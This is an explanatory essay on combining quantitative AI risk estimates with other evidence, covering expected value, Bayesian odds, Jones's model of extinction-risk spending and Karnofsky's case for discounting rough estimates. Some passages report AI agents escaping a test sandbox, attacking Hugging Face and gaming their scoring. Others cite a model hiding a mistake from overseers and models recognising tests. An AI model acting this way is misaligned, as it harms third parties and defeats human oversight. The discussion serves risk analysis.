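# Using Quantitative Risk Estimates with Other Evidence in Decisions about Advanced AI

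## Risk estimates and the decisions they inform

A quantitative risk estimate is a number for how likely a harm is, how large it would be, or both. Nuclear and aerospace engineers have used these estimates since the middle of the twentieth century to judge whether their systems are safe enough to run. Analysts now produce them for advanced AI, including estimates of the yearly damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks, the chance that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, and the chance that AI leads to human extinction. Decision-makers also have test results, incident reports, theoretical arguments and specialists' opinions, but most of this evidence does not include probabilities.

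Developers decide whether to start, continue or pause a training run, and whether to release a finished model, to whom and with what restrictions. Legislators and regulators decide what developers must do before training or releasing a model. Companies, governments and philanthropic funders decide how much to spend on safety research and safeguards.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 specialists about who should deal with AI risks. The panel placed the heaviest responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged users and the general public the most vulnerable. So the people who choose the level of risk are mostly not the people who bear it. Developers also disagree about how much they can decide on their own. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of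 Anthropic, called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. According to SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought this was too little and that the companies could stop unilaterally.

Lawmakers have begun to ask for risk estimates without specifying how to make them. The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act calls on developers to estimate and model systemic risk by "state of the art" methods, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code doesn't define that phrase. California's SB 53 specifies a size of harm, more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and requires developers to assess and publish their risks of contributing to it. Neither specifies what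 level of risk is acceptable, which is the question that *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) starts from. Companies have mostly responded by setting capability thresholds (levels of AI ability that trigger safeguards or a halt) rather than risk thresholds (limits on the harm itself).

### Expected value and the break-even probability

The standard way to turn probabilities into a choice is to compare the options' expected values. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a developer has finished a model and can release it to everyone, release it in stages to a limited group of users, or delay. The model will turn out either safe or dangerous.

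| Option | Payoff if safe | Payoff if dangerous | Expected value at 1% chance of danger | Expected value at 20% chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10 | −100 | 8.9 | −12 |
| Staged release | 7 | −8 | 6.85 | 4 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These payoffs are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and the unit could be anything that puts gains and losses on one scale. With *p* for the probability of danger, the arithmetic runs:

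- Full release: 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*
- Staged release: 7(1 − *p*) − 8*p* = 7 − 15*p*
- Delay: 0

At 1% full release comes out ahead. At 20% it is the worst of the three and staged release is the best.

The break-even probability for two options is the value of *p* at which the better one changes. Full and staged release are worth the same when 10 − 110*p* = 7 − 15*p*, which gives *p* = 3/95, or about 3.2%. Staged release and delay are worth the same when 7 − 15*p* = 0, which gives *p* = 7/15, or about 46.7%. Staged release is best between those two probabilities.

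A developer with this table therefore only needs to know which of three ranges the probability falls in. The best choice is the same at 5% and 40%, but different at 1%. The choice also depends on which options the developer considers. If it had considered only full release and delay, it would have released to everyone at any risk up to 9.1% (10/110), nearly three times the risk at which the staged option becomes preferable.

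### Where the probabilities come from

The risk estimates that the press quotes most come from surveys. In December 2024, AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016, asked them for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. About one in ten of the invited researchers replied. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because they now publish less in the venues used to compile the mailing list.

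Survey answers vary considerably with the wording of the question, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists among the known biases of expert surveys. In the same AI Impacts round, researchers put the even-odds date at 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and at 2098 for the automation of every occupation. Answers also vary widely between respondents. In one of the largest surveys, answers to the extinction question ran from 0% to 100%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) starts from that range and puts the same question to 241 language models. The models' result matched the researchers' latest median, but this is weak corroboration at best, because language models learn from text in which people have already stated such figures.

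A simpler problem for anyone planning a release is that the survey question covers all future AI. The developer in the example needs *p*, the chance that one particular system with particular safeguards turns out to be dangerous, and a 10% answer to the survey question is not an estimate of *p*.

A chain of conditional probabilities can make an estimate more specific to a particular system. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) quotes one from Wisakanto and colleagues that multiplies three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if someone does. With invented values of 50%, 20% and 10%, the result is 1%. People who disagree about the result can then look for the probability they disagree on. But errors multiply too. If all three values should have been twice as high, the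 result should have been 8%, which changes the choice in the table above from full release to staged release. Instead of exact probabilities, Wisakanto and colleagues use coarse bands that span orders of magnitude, which at least shows how rough the inputs are.

Economic models put the gains from AI, such as faster growth, and the losses, such as deaths, on a single scale of welfare. Modellers use them to calculate how much risk the gains would justify, or how much it would be worth giving up to lower the risk. They usually assume a probability of disaster. In the release example, safety work that cut the chance of danger from 20% to 10% would raise the value of staged release from 4 to 5.5, so the developer should be willing to give up as much as 1.5 units for it. The results depend heavily on how bad the modeller takes a catastrophe to be. Changing the worst payoff from −100 to −1,000 lowers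 the chance of danger above which staged release is better than full release from 3.2% to 0.3%.

Engineering risk models have been used the longest, though in fields other than AI. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, assigned a probability to each, and combined the probabilities. Murray and colleagues adapt this approach to AI by calculating risk as the product of three terms: how often someone sets off a harmful sequence of events, the probability that the whole sequence succeeds, and the amount of harm that results. For cyberattacks, they split the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year.

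In an invented example, 50 criminal groups each make four attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $2 million of damage, for a total of $20 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to six per group and the success rate to 10%, the total becomes $60 million, so the AI "uplift" is $40 million. In the real method, experts give a range for each input and a computer draws from those ranges many times (a Monte Carlo simulation), which produces a spread of possible damages rather than a single total.

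In principle, this method is the easiest of the four to check, but nobody can yet check its estimates for catastrophes. An actuary can compare a flood model with flood records, but the AI catastrophes at issue have not happened. Jackson and colleagues raise two further problems. First, most current models treat their inputs as independent, but an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Second, any model covers only the scenarios its builders chose, so its total may be a lower bound on the risk. This is acceptable when comparing two safeguards, but much less so when declaring a system safe.

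These sources seldom estimate the chance of the same event, and many apparent conflicts between their figures disappear once the events are defined. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years, which sounds far more alarming than the AI Impacts median. But the panel's definition of "catastrophic" included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, a much lower bar than extinction. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

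The unit of counting has a similar effect. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) shows that harm may be improbable in any one interaction with a system but very probable at least once over a year of interactions. If each conversation carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful case in a million conversations would be 63%.

### Evidence that comes without a probability

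Capability tests measure what a model can do, which is only part of what a risk estimate requires. If a model writes working attack code in a test, the result shows that it can write such code. How often anyone would use that ability, against whom and with what result depends on attackers and defenders who are not part of the test. Failure is harder to interpret than success, since a model may fail because the testers gave it poor tools, or because it recognised the test and behaved differently. *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, a web page from the PRA (probabilistic risk assessment) for AI project, therefore treats empirical results as a lower bound on danger. It recommends that assessors rely more on theory and analytical models where no precedent exists.

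Incidents show what has happened outside the conditions that testers planned. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. SMARTmania reports that they found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to get round it. The incident shows that such breakouts can happen, but estimating how often would require a count of comparable tests that ended without one. Incident records in general are also subject to selective reporting and often lack detail on what the AI system contributed.

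Theoretical arguments can cover systems that nobody has built. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the goals developers specify in training will stop being the ones that matter once a system can rewrite itself, and that engineers cannot inspect the plans of a network they have grown rather than designed. They conclude that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. Yudkowsky declines to put a percentage on this, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. If the premises hold, the probability of danger is high for a whole class of future systems, whatever today's tests show. But tests on present systems bear on those premises only indirectly, so a reader who doubts one of them has no quick way to check it.

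Experts often describe risks in words rather than numbers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In the release example, a "meaningful" risk might be 2% or 30%, and those two figures would lead to different decisions. Murray and colleagues add that vague predictions are hard to prove wrong, so forecasters learn little from them. Even so, a number can suggest more certainty than its author claims. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade not unreasonable, but said in the same interview that "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

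*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that risk-management standards allow risk to be expressed in words, broad bands or exact numbers, depending on the purpose. A common grid of likelihood against severity can rank risks for attention, but it cannot show whether a system's risk is above or below 3.2% unless someone assigns probabilities to its categories.

### Chance, ignorance and the shape of the model

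A probability can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty, or chance, comes from variation in the world, while epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance, comes from lack of knowledge. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) separates them with the example of a six-sided die. An observer has seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. Based on those faces, the chance of rolling a star is one in three. But the hidden faces could all be blank or all have stars, so the true chance could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six. An estimate of "one in three" accounts for the chance in the roll but doesn't show how much the observer doesn't know about the die.

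Lohn thinks uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance, and the 250-fold gap he cites between the estimates of sceptical and concerned forecasters is hard to explain otherwise. *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar distinction between the probability that a bridge collapses and a personal probability of AI doom. Engineers can base the bridge figure on the record of other bridges, but no such record exists for an unprecedented catastrophe.

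This distinction matters even to someone who relies only on expected value. Suppose the developer thinks the probability of danger is either 1% or 39%, with each equally credible. The average is 20%, so staged release is still best, with an expected value of 4. If a study could reveal which figure is right, the developer would choose full release at 1%, worth 8.9, and staged release at 39%, worth 1.15, for an average of about 5.03. The study is therefore worth up to about one unit. If the 20% were pure chance, like the roll of a fair die, the study would be worth nothing because it could not improve the estimate.

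Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the right input values for a model whose form everyone accepts, such as whether *p* is 1% or 20%, or whether the worst payoff is −100 or −1,000. Model uncertainty means not knowing whether the model has the right form or leaves out something important. For example, the release table assumes that delay does no harm. Suppose instead that a rival will release a similar system without precautions if the developer waits, so that delay is worth −20 when such systems are dangerous. Staged release then beats delay at every probability, and the 46.7% break-even point disappears. A better estimate of *p* would not have revealed this. A sensitivity analysis, which changes a model's inputs or structure to see how the answer changes, would reveal it only if someone had thought of the rival.

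There are four competing views on how to decide under these conditions. The first is to combine all the evidence, including how much is unknown, into a single expected-value calculation. The second is to discount fragile estimates and weigh separate arguments against each other. The third is to look for policies that do not depend on an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and the fourth is to use risk models alongside fixed safety rules.

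## The case for one expected-value calculation

Supporters of a single calculation want decision-makers to express everything they know, including how uncertain they are, as probabilities and then choose the option with the highest expected value. Supporters need not think the numbers are accurate. They claim that decision-makers who refuse to write numbers down make the same judgements anyway, but in a way that makes mistakes harder to notice.

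### Coherence and implied probabilities

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, working separately in the 1920s and 1930s, based probability on betting. Suppose a board member thinks $20 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if a model turns out dangerous, and $70 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it turns out safe. Someone can buy both tickets from her for $90, and she will have to pay out $100 whatever happens. She avoids a certain loss only if her two prices add up to $100, which means her degrees of belief add up to 1, as probabilities do. Similar bets lead to the other rules of probability.

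A related argument starts from preferences. An executive who prefers full release to staged release, staged release to delay, and delay to full release would pay a small fee for each switch and end up with her original option and less money. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences avoid such cycles and meet a few other conditions chooses as if maximising expected value on some scale. In 1954 Leonard Savage extended the result to cases where no probabilities are given, showing that preferences that satisfy his conditions imply both probabilities and values.

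Under these arguments, a person's probabilities must be consistent with each other but need not be accurate, so one person can coherently put the probability of catastrophe at 0.01% and another at 90%. The arguments also rely on the assumption that people will take either side of a bet at a single price and can rank any two options. A board member who would pay at most $5 for the danger ticket and sell it for no less than $40 has no single probability of danger, yet the trick above doesn't work on her.

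A developer who declines to estimate the risk still has to decide about the release. If she accepts the payoffs in the release example and releases to everyone, she is acting as if the chance of danger were below 3.2%, the break-even point between full and staged release. This is the strongest reply to people who think that no one can honestly give a probability.

The reply works only if everyone agrees on the payoffs. A developer who delays may think danger is more likely than not, or may think that a staged release of a dangerous model would cause a loss of 30 units instead of 8, which would make delay the best choice even at a 20% probability of danger. The choice depends on both probabilities and values, so an outsider cannot infer either from the choice alone.

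Writing the assumptions down lets other people test them one at a time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that wants more computing power for safety research and can take it from its customers or from its work on stronger models. Gan sets the probability of catastrophe without the extra research at 75%, and then at 25%. In the main policy he tests, the extra research lowers the probability to 51% in the first case and 14% in the second. But the point at which one source of computing power becomes cheaper than the other is the same in both cases, so two people who disagree about the probability of catastrophe could still agree on which source to use.

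A common scale also lets governments compare AI with other dangers. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they set health, safety and environmental rules. If a car safety rule costs $2 million for each life it saves and an AI safeguard costs $50 million for each life, a government has some reason to spend its next dollar on car safety. Calculating the safeguard's cost per life requires a probability for the AI harm.

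### Evidence as odds

Evidence without numbers enters the calculation through Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 2% chance that a model is dangerous (its prior). A testing team then reports that the model tried to hide a mistake from the people overseeing it. If the developer estimates that such a report would be 50% likely if the model were dangerous and 10% likely if it were safe, the likelihood ratio is 5.

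- Odds before the report: 2 to 98
- Odds after the report: 10 to 98
- Probability of danger: 10/108, or about 9%

In the release example, this moves the best choice from full release to staged release. The 50% and the 10% are judgements, since nobody has a large sample of dangerous and safe models to count. But they may not need to be precise, because staged release is best both at a likelihood ratio of 2, which would give a probability of about 4%, and at a ratio of 10, which would give about 17%.

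Reassuring evidence works the same way. Suppose 90% of safe models would pass a certain test, and so would 60% of dangerous ones, some of them because they recognised the test. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of two-thirds, and lowers the probability of danger from 2% to 1.3%. The change is small because a dangerous model would probably pass too.

An expected-value calculation can include a theoretical argument by giving its premises a probability. Suppose someone gives Yudkowsky and Soares's premises about superhuman AI a 10% chance of being true, and thinks disaster is 90% likely if they hold and 1% likely if they don't. Her overall probability of disaster is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 1%, or 9.9%. She can take the argument seriously without accepting it, and a critic can see that nearly all of her estimate depends on the 10% she gave the premises.

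If the developer receives a second report of the same behaviour, also with a likelihood ratio of 5, multiplying again turns 10 to 98 into 50 to 98, or about 34%. This is correct only if the two reports are independent given whether the model is dangerous. If the second team merely summarised the first team's logs, treating its report as new evidence would be double counting. That report would have appeared whether the model was dangerous or safe, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 9%.

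Most real cases fall in between. The second team might run its own test but borrow the first team's prompts. Having read the first report, the developer might expect a matching result 90% of the time if the model is dangerous and 60% of the time if it is safe. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and the probability rises to about 13%. In general, the likelihood ratio for a new piece of evidence must account for everything already counted. If the developer wrongly multiplied in a third write-up of the original logs like the others, the probability would rise to 72% and the decision would change from staged release to delay.

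Overlap of this kind is common in evidence about AI. METR and Redwood Research both investigated the attack on Hugging Face, but their findings concern the same incident. If researchers answer a survey after reading about the attack, their answers also reflect it. A developer who uses the survey result as a prior and then updates on the attack has counted the attack twice.

People who weigh evidence informally also double count, probably more often, because nothing prompts them to ask what the third alarming report adds to the first two. The odds calculation prompts people to ask this, but they still have to estimate the answer themselves. When dozens of reports share authors, methods and source material, estimating how much each one adds may be harder than estimating the final probability directly.

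### How much to spend on reducing extinction risk

The fullest attempt at an expected-value calculation for AI catastrophe is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Jones takes the development of AI as given and asks what share of GDP people should spend on making it safer. In 2024 he had modelled how much extinction risk faster growth would justify, and in 2026 Nick Bostrom modelled a related question, when to deploy superintelligence.

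Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. These comparisons leave out how much the spending would reduce the risk, so he builds a model.

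In the model, a representative person has income *y*, spends *x* of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, *c*. The catastrophe either happens once, at the end of a period of about ten years, or never. The person chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *βV*

Here *u*(*c*) is the wellbeing that comes from consumption now, *δ*(*x*) is the probability of extinction after spending *x*, *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life, and *β* discounts it because it lies in the future. The person should keep spending until the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in survival, or *u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*)*βV*. Multiplying both sides by *x*, dividing by *u*′(*c*)*c*, and writing *s* for the share of income spent gives Jones's main condition:

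*s*/(1 − *s*) = elasticity × risk × value of life

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, dividing $10 million by average US consumption of $56,000 a year to get about 180. He uses an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, which gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. On these figures, which he regards as low, it could be worth spending at least 1.8% of GDP to reduce the risk.

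To find the best level of spending, Jones has to specify how the risk falls as spending rises. In his baseline, the risk starts at 1% and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, so the risk would fall from 1% to 0.75%. Another year's GDP would remove half of the removable part that remained, and so on. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. He places no value on future generations in this calculation.

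| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk starts at 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
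| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective spending can reduce the amount worth spending. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, the best share of GDP to spend is lower than in the baseline because less money is needed to reduce the risk.

The baseline answer is nearly nine times the rough one, mostly because the elasticity at the baseline optimum is 0.275, more than 27 times the rough figure of 0.01. The full model therefore does little to confirm the rough estimate. Lashkari (2025) compares the two in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. An elasticity of 0.01 implies spending about $1,000 a person, while the baseline implies 16% of $86,000, or nearly $14,000. His slide has question marks over the step that uses 0.01.

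Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from ranges. The starting risk varied from 0% to 2%, the share of it that could be removed from 0% to 100%, the share of that removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove from 0% to 99%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs. It was zero in 33.1% of them and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. When the range for the starting risk was extended to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 12.8%.

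Jones's simulations work better as a sensitivity analysis than as an expected-value calculation. The 65.1% figure depends on the ranges Jones chose and on giving every value within a range equal weight, so it is not the probability that spending 1% of GDP is worthwhile. The 8.1% figure is the average of the best spending levels from each run. For someone unsure which run describes the real world, an expected-value calculation would find the one level of spending that does best on average across all the runs, which may differ from 8.1%.

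### When the best amount is zero

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar does less good than it costs. Jones's approximate condition for this is

effectiveness × years of spending × willingness to pay < 1

Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove. Willingness to pay is the value of removing all of that risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. The best amount to spend is zero when the starting risk is too low or spending does too little to reduce it. For example, a starting risk of 0.1% lowers the left side to 0.3, and making spending a fifth as effective lowers it to 0.6.

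The factor of ten in that condition is hard to justify because it includes the effect of ten years' spending but appears to set that effect against only one year's cost. By Jones's figures, removing all of the removable risk is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP, but spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. If the person has to pay in all ten years, spending an extra percentage point of GDP each year costs 10% of a year's GDP over the decade, and the resulting reduction in risk is worth about 3%, so the best amount to spend at the baseline values is zero. With the full cost included, the same equations give 15.8% only if the starting risk is 10% instead of 1%.

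The median estimate in the latest AI Impacts survey is a 10% risk, so someone who accepts that figure could still defend spending on this scale. But Jones chose 1% so that his conclusion would not depend on high estimates. He repeated the simulation results unchanged in his August 2025 slides, and in the abstract of the book chapter version he still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most of the cases he considers.

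### Which inputs rest on data

The value of a life and average consumption have the firmest basis. Government agencies use the value of a life in real decisions, and average consumption comes from national accounts. The 1% risk is a judgement, deliberately set below the survey medians of 5% and 10% that Jones cites. The removable share, the length of the period and the effectiveness of spending are assumptions. Jones says only that an elasticity of at least 0.01 "seems plausible", and he puts a question mark after it in the equation.

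Effectiveness is the most important input, because neither a high risk nor a high value of life justifies spending that achieves nothing. It also has the least evidence behind it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Dario Amodei has argued that today's models make such research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan treats this as a reason for optimism, but not as a number a regulator could use.

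Gan instead calculates how productive safety research would have to be. In his scenario, a regulator wants to cap the monthly risk and delay AI development by no more than a year. The research would have to halve the risk about 5.8 times, which would take at least 17.2 months at the productivity he infers from another group's judgements. The schedule allows 30 months, so the regulator can meet both goals only if productivity is at least 57% of the inferred value. Even that may not be enough, because some computing power has to go to development. Gan also reports the risk and the cost to customers separately, so readers have to weigh one against the other themselves.

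### Objections to Jones's calculation

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, doubts that $10 million a life is the right figure for extinction. Agencies use it for road and air safety, where the people who pay get most of the benefit. If one country pays to prevent human extinction, every other country benefits too and has a reason to leave the spending to others. She compares AI with asteroids, which pose a similar problem, and estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion to cut the ten-year risk of a devastating strike by 1.2 in 100,000. Spread over 340 million people, that implies a value of about $0.75 million a life, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark. Putting her figure into Jones's condition gives 0.3, so the best amount to spend would be zero even with his way of counting costs.

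Chevalier accepts that Jones may be right about what people should spend. Her figure describes what a government did, and as she points out, the public may be bad at judging small probabilities. It is also hard to infer a person's beliefs or values from a choice, since low spending on asteroids could reflect a low value of life, a low estimate of the risk, or little thought about either.

Other critics doubt that spending on safety can reduce the risk without slowing AI development. Gans, in *i think we will be ok*, argues that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI progress dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. Lashkari argues that most proposals for reducing the risk would also slow development. If they are right, people would have to give up some growth and medical progress to reduce the risk, and Jones's model leaves out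 that loss.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals conflict with people's, would harm them, when it might have reasons to help. An expected-value calculation can easily include this objection as one more conditional probability, which lowers the estimated risk.

Economists also disagree about how a greater threat of extinction should affect spending to reduce it. In Jones's model, a higher starting risk raises this spending in every case he reports. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, because people who expect the human future to be short have less reason to invest in it. The difference may come from the kind of risk. Jones models a single danger that money can reduce. Adding a danger that money could not reduce would lower the value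 of the future being protected. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), which uses a separate model, finds that people should be willing to pay very large amounts to avoid an AI catastrophe, and that actual spending on AI safety is close to zero as a share of GDP.

Supporters of the single calculation can answer most of these objections by correcting an input. They can lower the value of life, add the cost of slower growth, or shrink a fragile estimate towards a prior. Lashkari raises one objection that they cannot answer this way. Some people are averse to ambiguity, and prefer the option with the highest worst-case expected value across all the probabilities they consider possible. If the chance of danger in the release example could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, they would choose staged release, whose expected value never falls below 4, however likely they thought the low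 end was. This choice rule is inconsistent by Savage's conditions. People who follow it can reply that his conditions are too demanding for someone who has no good basis for a probability.

Jones does not insist on a precise figure. Gilson (2026) quotes him as saying that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". In a May lecture, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) suggested that spending a third of 1% of US GDP, or $100 billion, is easy to justify. That is about one-fiftieth of his baseline share.

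Checking this smaller proposal does not require choosing a value for effectiveness. Spending $100 billion a year for ten years would cost the United States about $2,900 a person. At $10 million a life, and counting only American lives, that is worth paying if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.97%. On Jones's baseline assumptions, the money would lower the risk only to about 0.99%, so it would have to be nearly three times as effective as he assumes. That is a modest requirement given that nobody has measured how effective the spending would be, and the first dollars might do much more good than later ones. But the value of a life has no bearing on whether safety research can achieve that reduction.

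## The case for discounting fragile estimates and weighing separate arguments

Jones's answer is a single number, and readers can't tell from it how much is guesswork. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks decision-makers should give such numbers less weight than well-founded ones.

In GiveWell's *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky argued that people should adjust a rough estimate towards what they would have expected without it, and adjust it more the rougher it is. In 2014 he also recommended weighing several separate arguments and limiting how much any shaky one can count. He was writing about charity, but one of the claims he disputed was that preventing human extinction must be the best cause because "any imaginable probability of success" would justify it.

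### Pulling an estimate towards a prior

A restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is probably better than one with three reviews averaging 5. Karnofsky points to the website BeerAdvocate, which accounts for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average, to each beer's real ones. A beer with one five-star review then scores only 3.78, while a beer with a hundred scores 4.88. By the same rule, the first restaurant would score 4.70 and the second 3.97.

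Estimates of the good an action will do don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky uses the likely size of the error instead. Dario Amodei, long before he headed Anthropic, worked out the formula at GiveWell's request. It assumes a normal (bell-shaped) prior with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and an unbiased estimate *x* whose error is also normal, with standard deviation *e*. Bayes' rule then gives

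adjusted estimate = (*m*/*s*² + *x*/*e*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²)

The adjusted estimate is an average of the prior mean and the original estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate *x* with standard error *e* becomes *x*/(1 + *e*²). An estimate of 10 therefore becomes 5 if its standard error is 1, and about 0.1 if its standard error is 10.

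An unbiased estimate needs this correction because very good actions are rare. If most actions do about as much good as the average one, an action with an outstanding estimate is more likely to be an ordinary one that someone overestimated than an outstanding one.

In the release example, full release is worth 8.9 and staged release 6.85 when the chance of danger is 1%. Suppose the developer's past releases were worth 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The estimate for full release has a standard error of 3, because it depends heavily on the probability of danger and the size of the worst loss, while the estimate for staged release has a standard error of 1. Adjusting each estimate toward the past average gives 5.5 for full release and 6.3 for staged release. Staged release is now the better choice, even though the developer still puts the chance of danger at 1%.

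Supporters of a single expected-value calculation can accept all of this, since the formula is an expected-value calculation that includes a prior. They would add that the formula is correct only if the original estimate left the prior out. If a developer had already considered past releases when she settled on 1%, applying the formula would count them twice.

Unlike them, Karnofsky doubts that people can usually make the adjustment with a formula. The formula needs a prior, and the prior depends on a debatable choice of reference class. A new model, for example, could be compared with the company's earlier models, with all software, or with the first use of other dangerous technologies. He thinks his intuition draws on far more information than he could name and justify, so he prefers to state it openly as an intuition and let others challenge it. He also distrusts the common habit of multiplying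 a doubtful estimate by 10% or 20% to be safe, because the right discount depends on how rough the estimate is, how strong the prior is, and how far the estimate is from the prior.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their example, which the forum entry *Optimizer’s curse* quotes, three options are all worth exactly 0 and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the option chosen on that basis falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85. With ten such options, the average shortfall would be 1.54.

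The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ more, because the option ranked first is then more often the best one. Smith and Winkler (2007) found a mistake in the simulation behind their original figures for this pattern, but the pattern remained after they corrected it.

The optimizer's curse affects alarming estimates as well as attractive ones. A government that ranks two dozen AI risks by estimated severity has probably overestimated the top risk, just as a funder who picks the most promising of 50 safety proposals has probably overestimated its value.

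Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting every estimate towards a prior before ranking the options. If all the estimates have the same standard error and the same prior, this lowers the highest estimate without changing which option ranks first. The ranking can change when the errors differ. For example, suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A well-tested safeguard with an estimated value of 2 and a standard error of 0.5 has an adjusted value of 1.6, while a speculative research programme with an estimated value of 5 and a standard error of 3 has an adjusted value of 0.5.

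### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

*Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, Karnofsky's 2014 essay for GiveWell, contrasts two ways of making a decision. In sequence thinking, a person breaks the decision into a chain of questions, makes a best guess at each, and accepts the conclusion that follows. In cluster thinking, a person considers the decision from several perspectives, notes which choice each one supports, and weighs those conclusions against each other. One perspective can be an expected-value calculation, and others might be expert opinion or the record of similar decisions.

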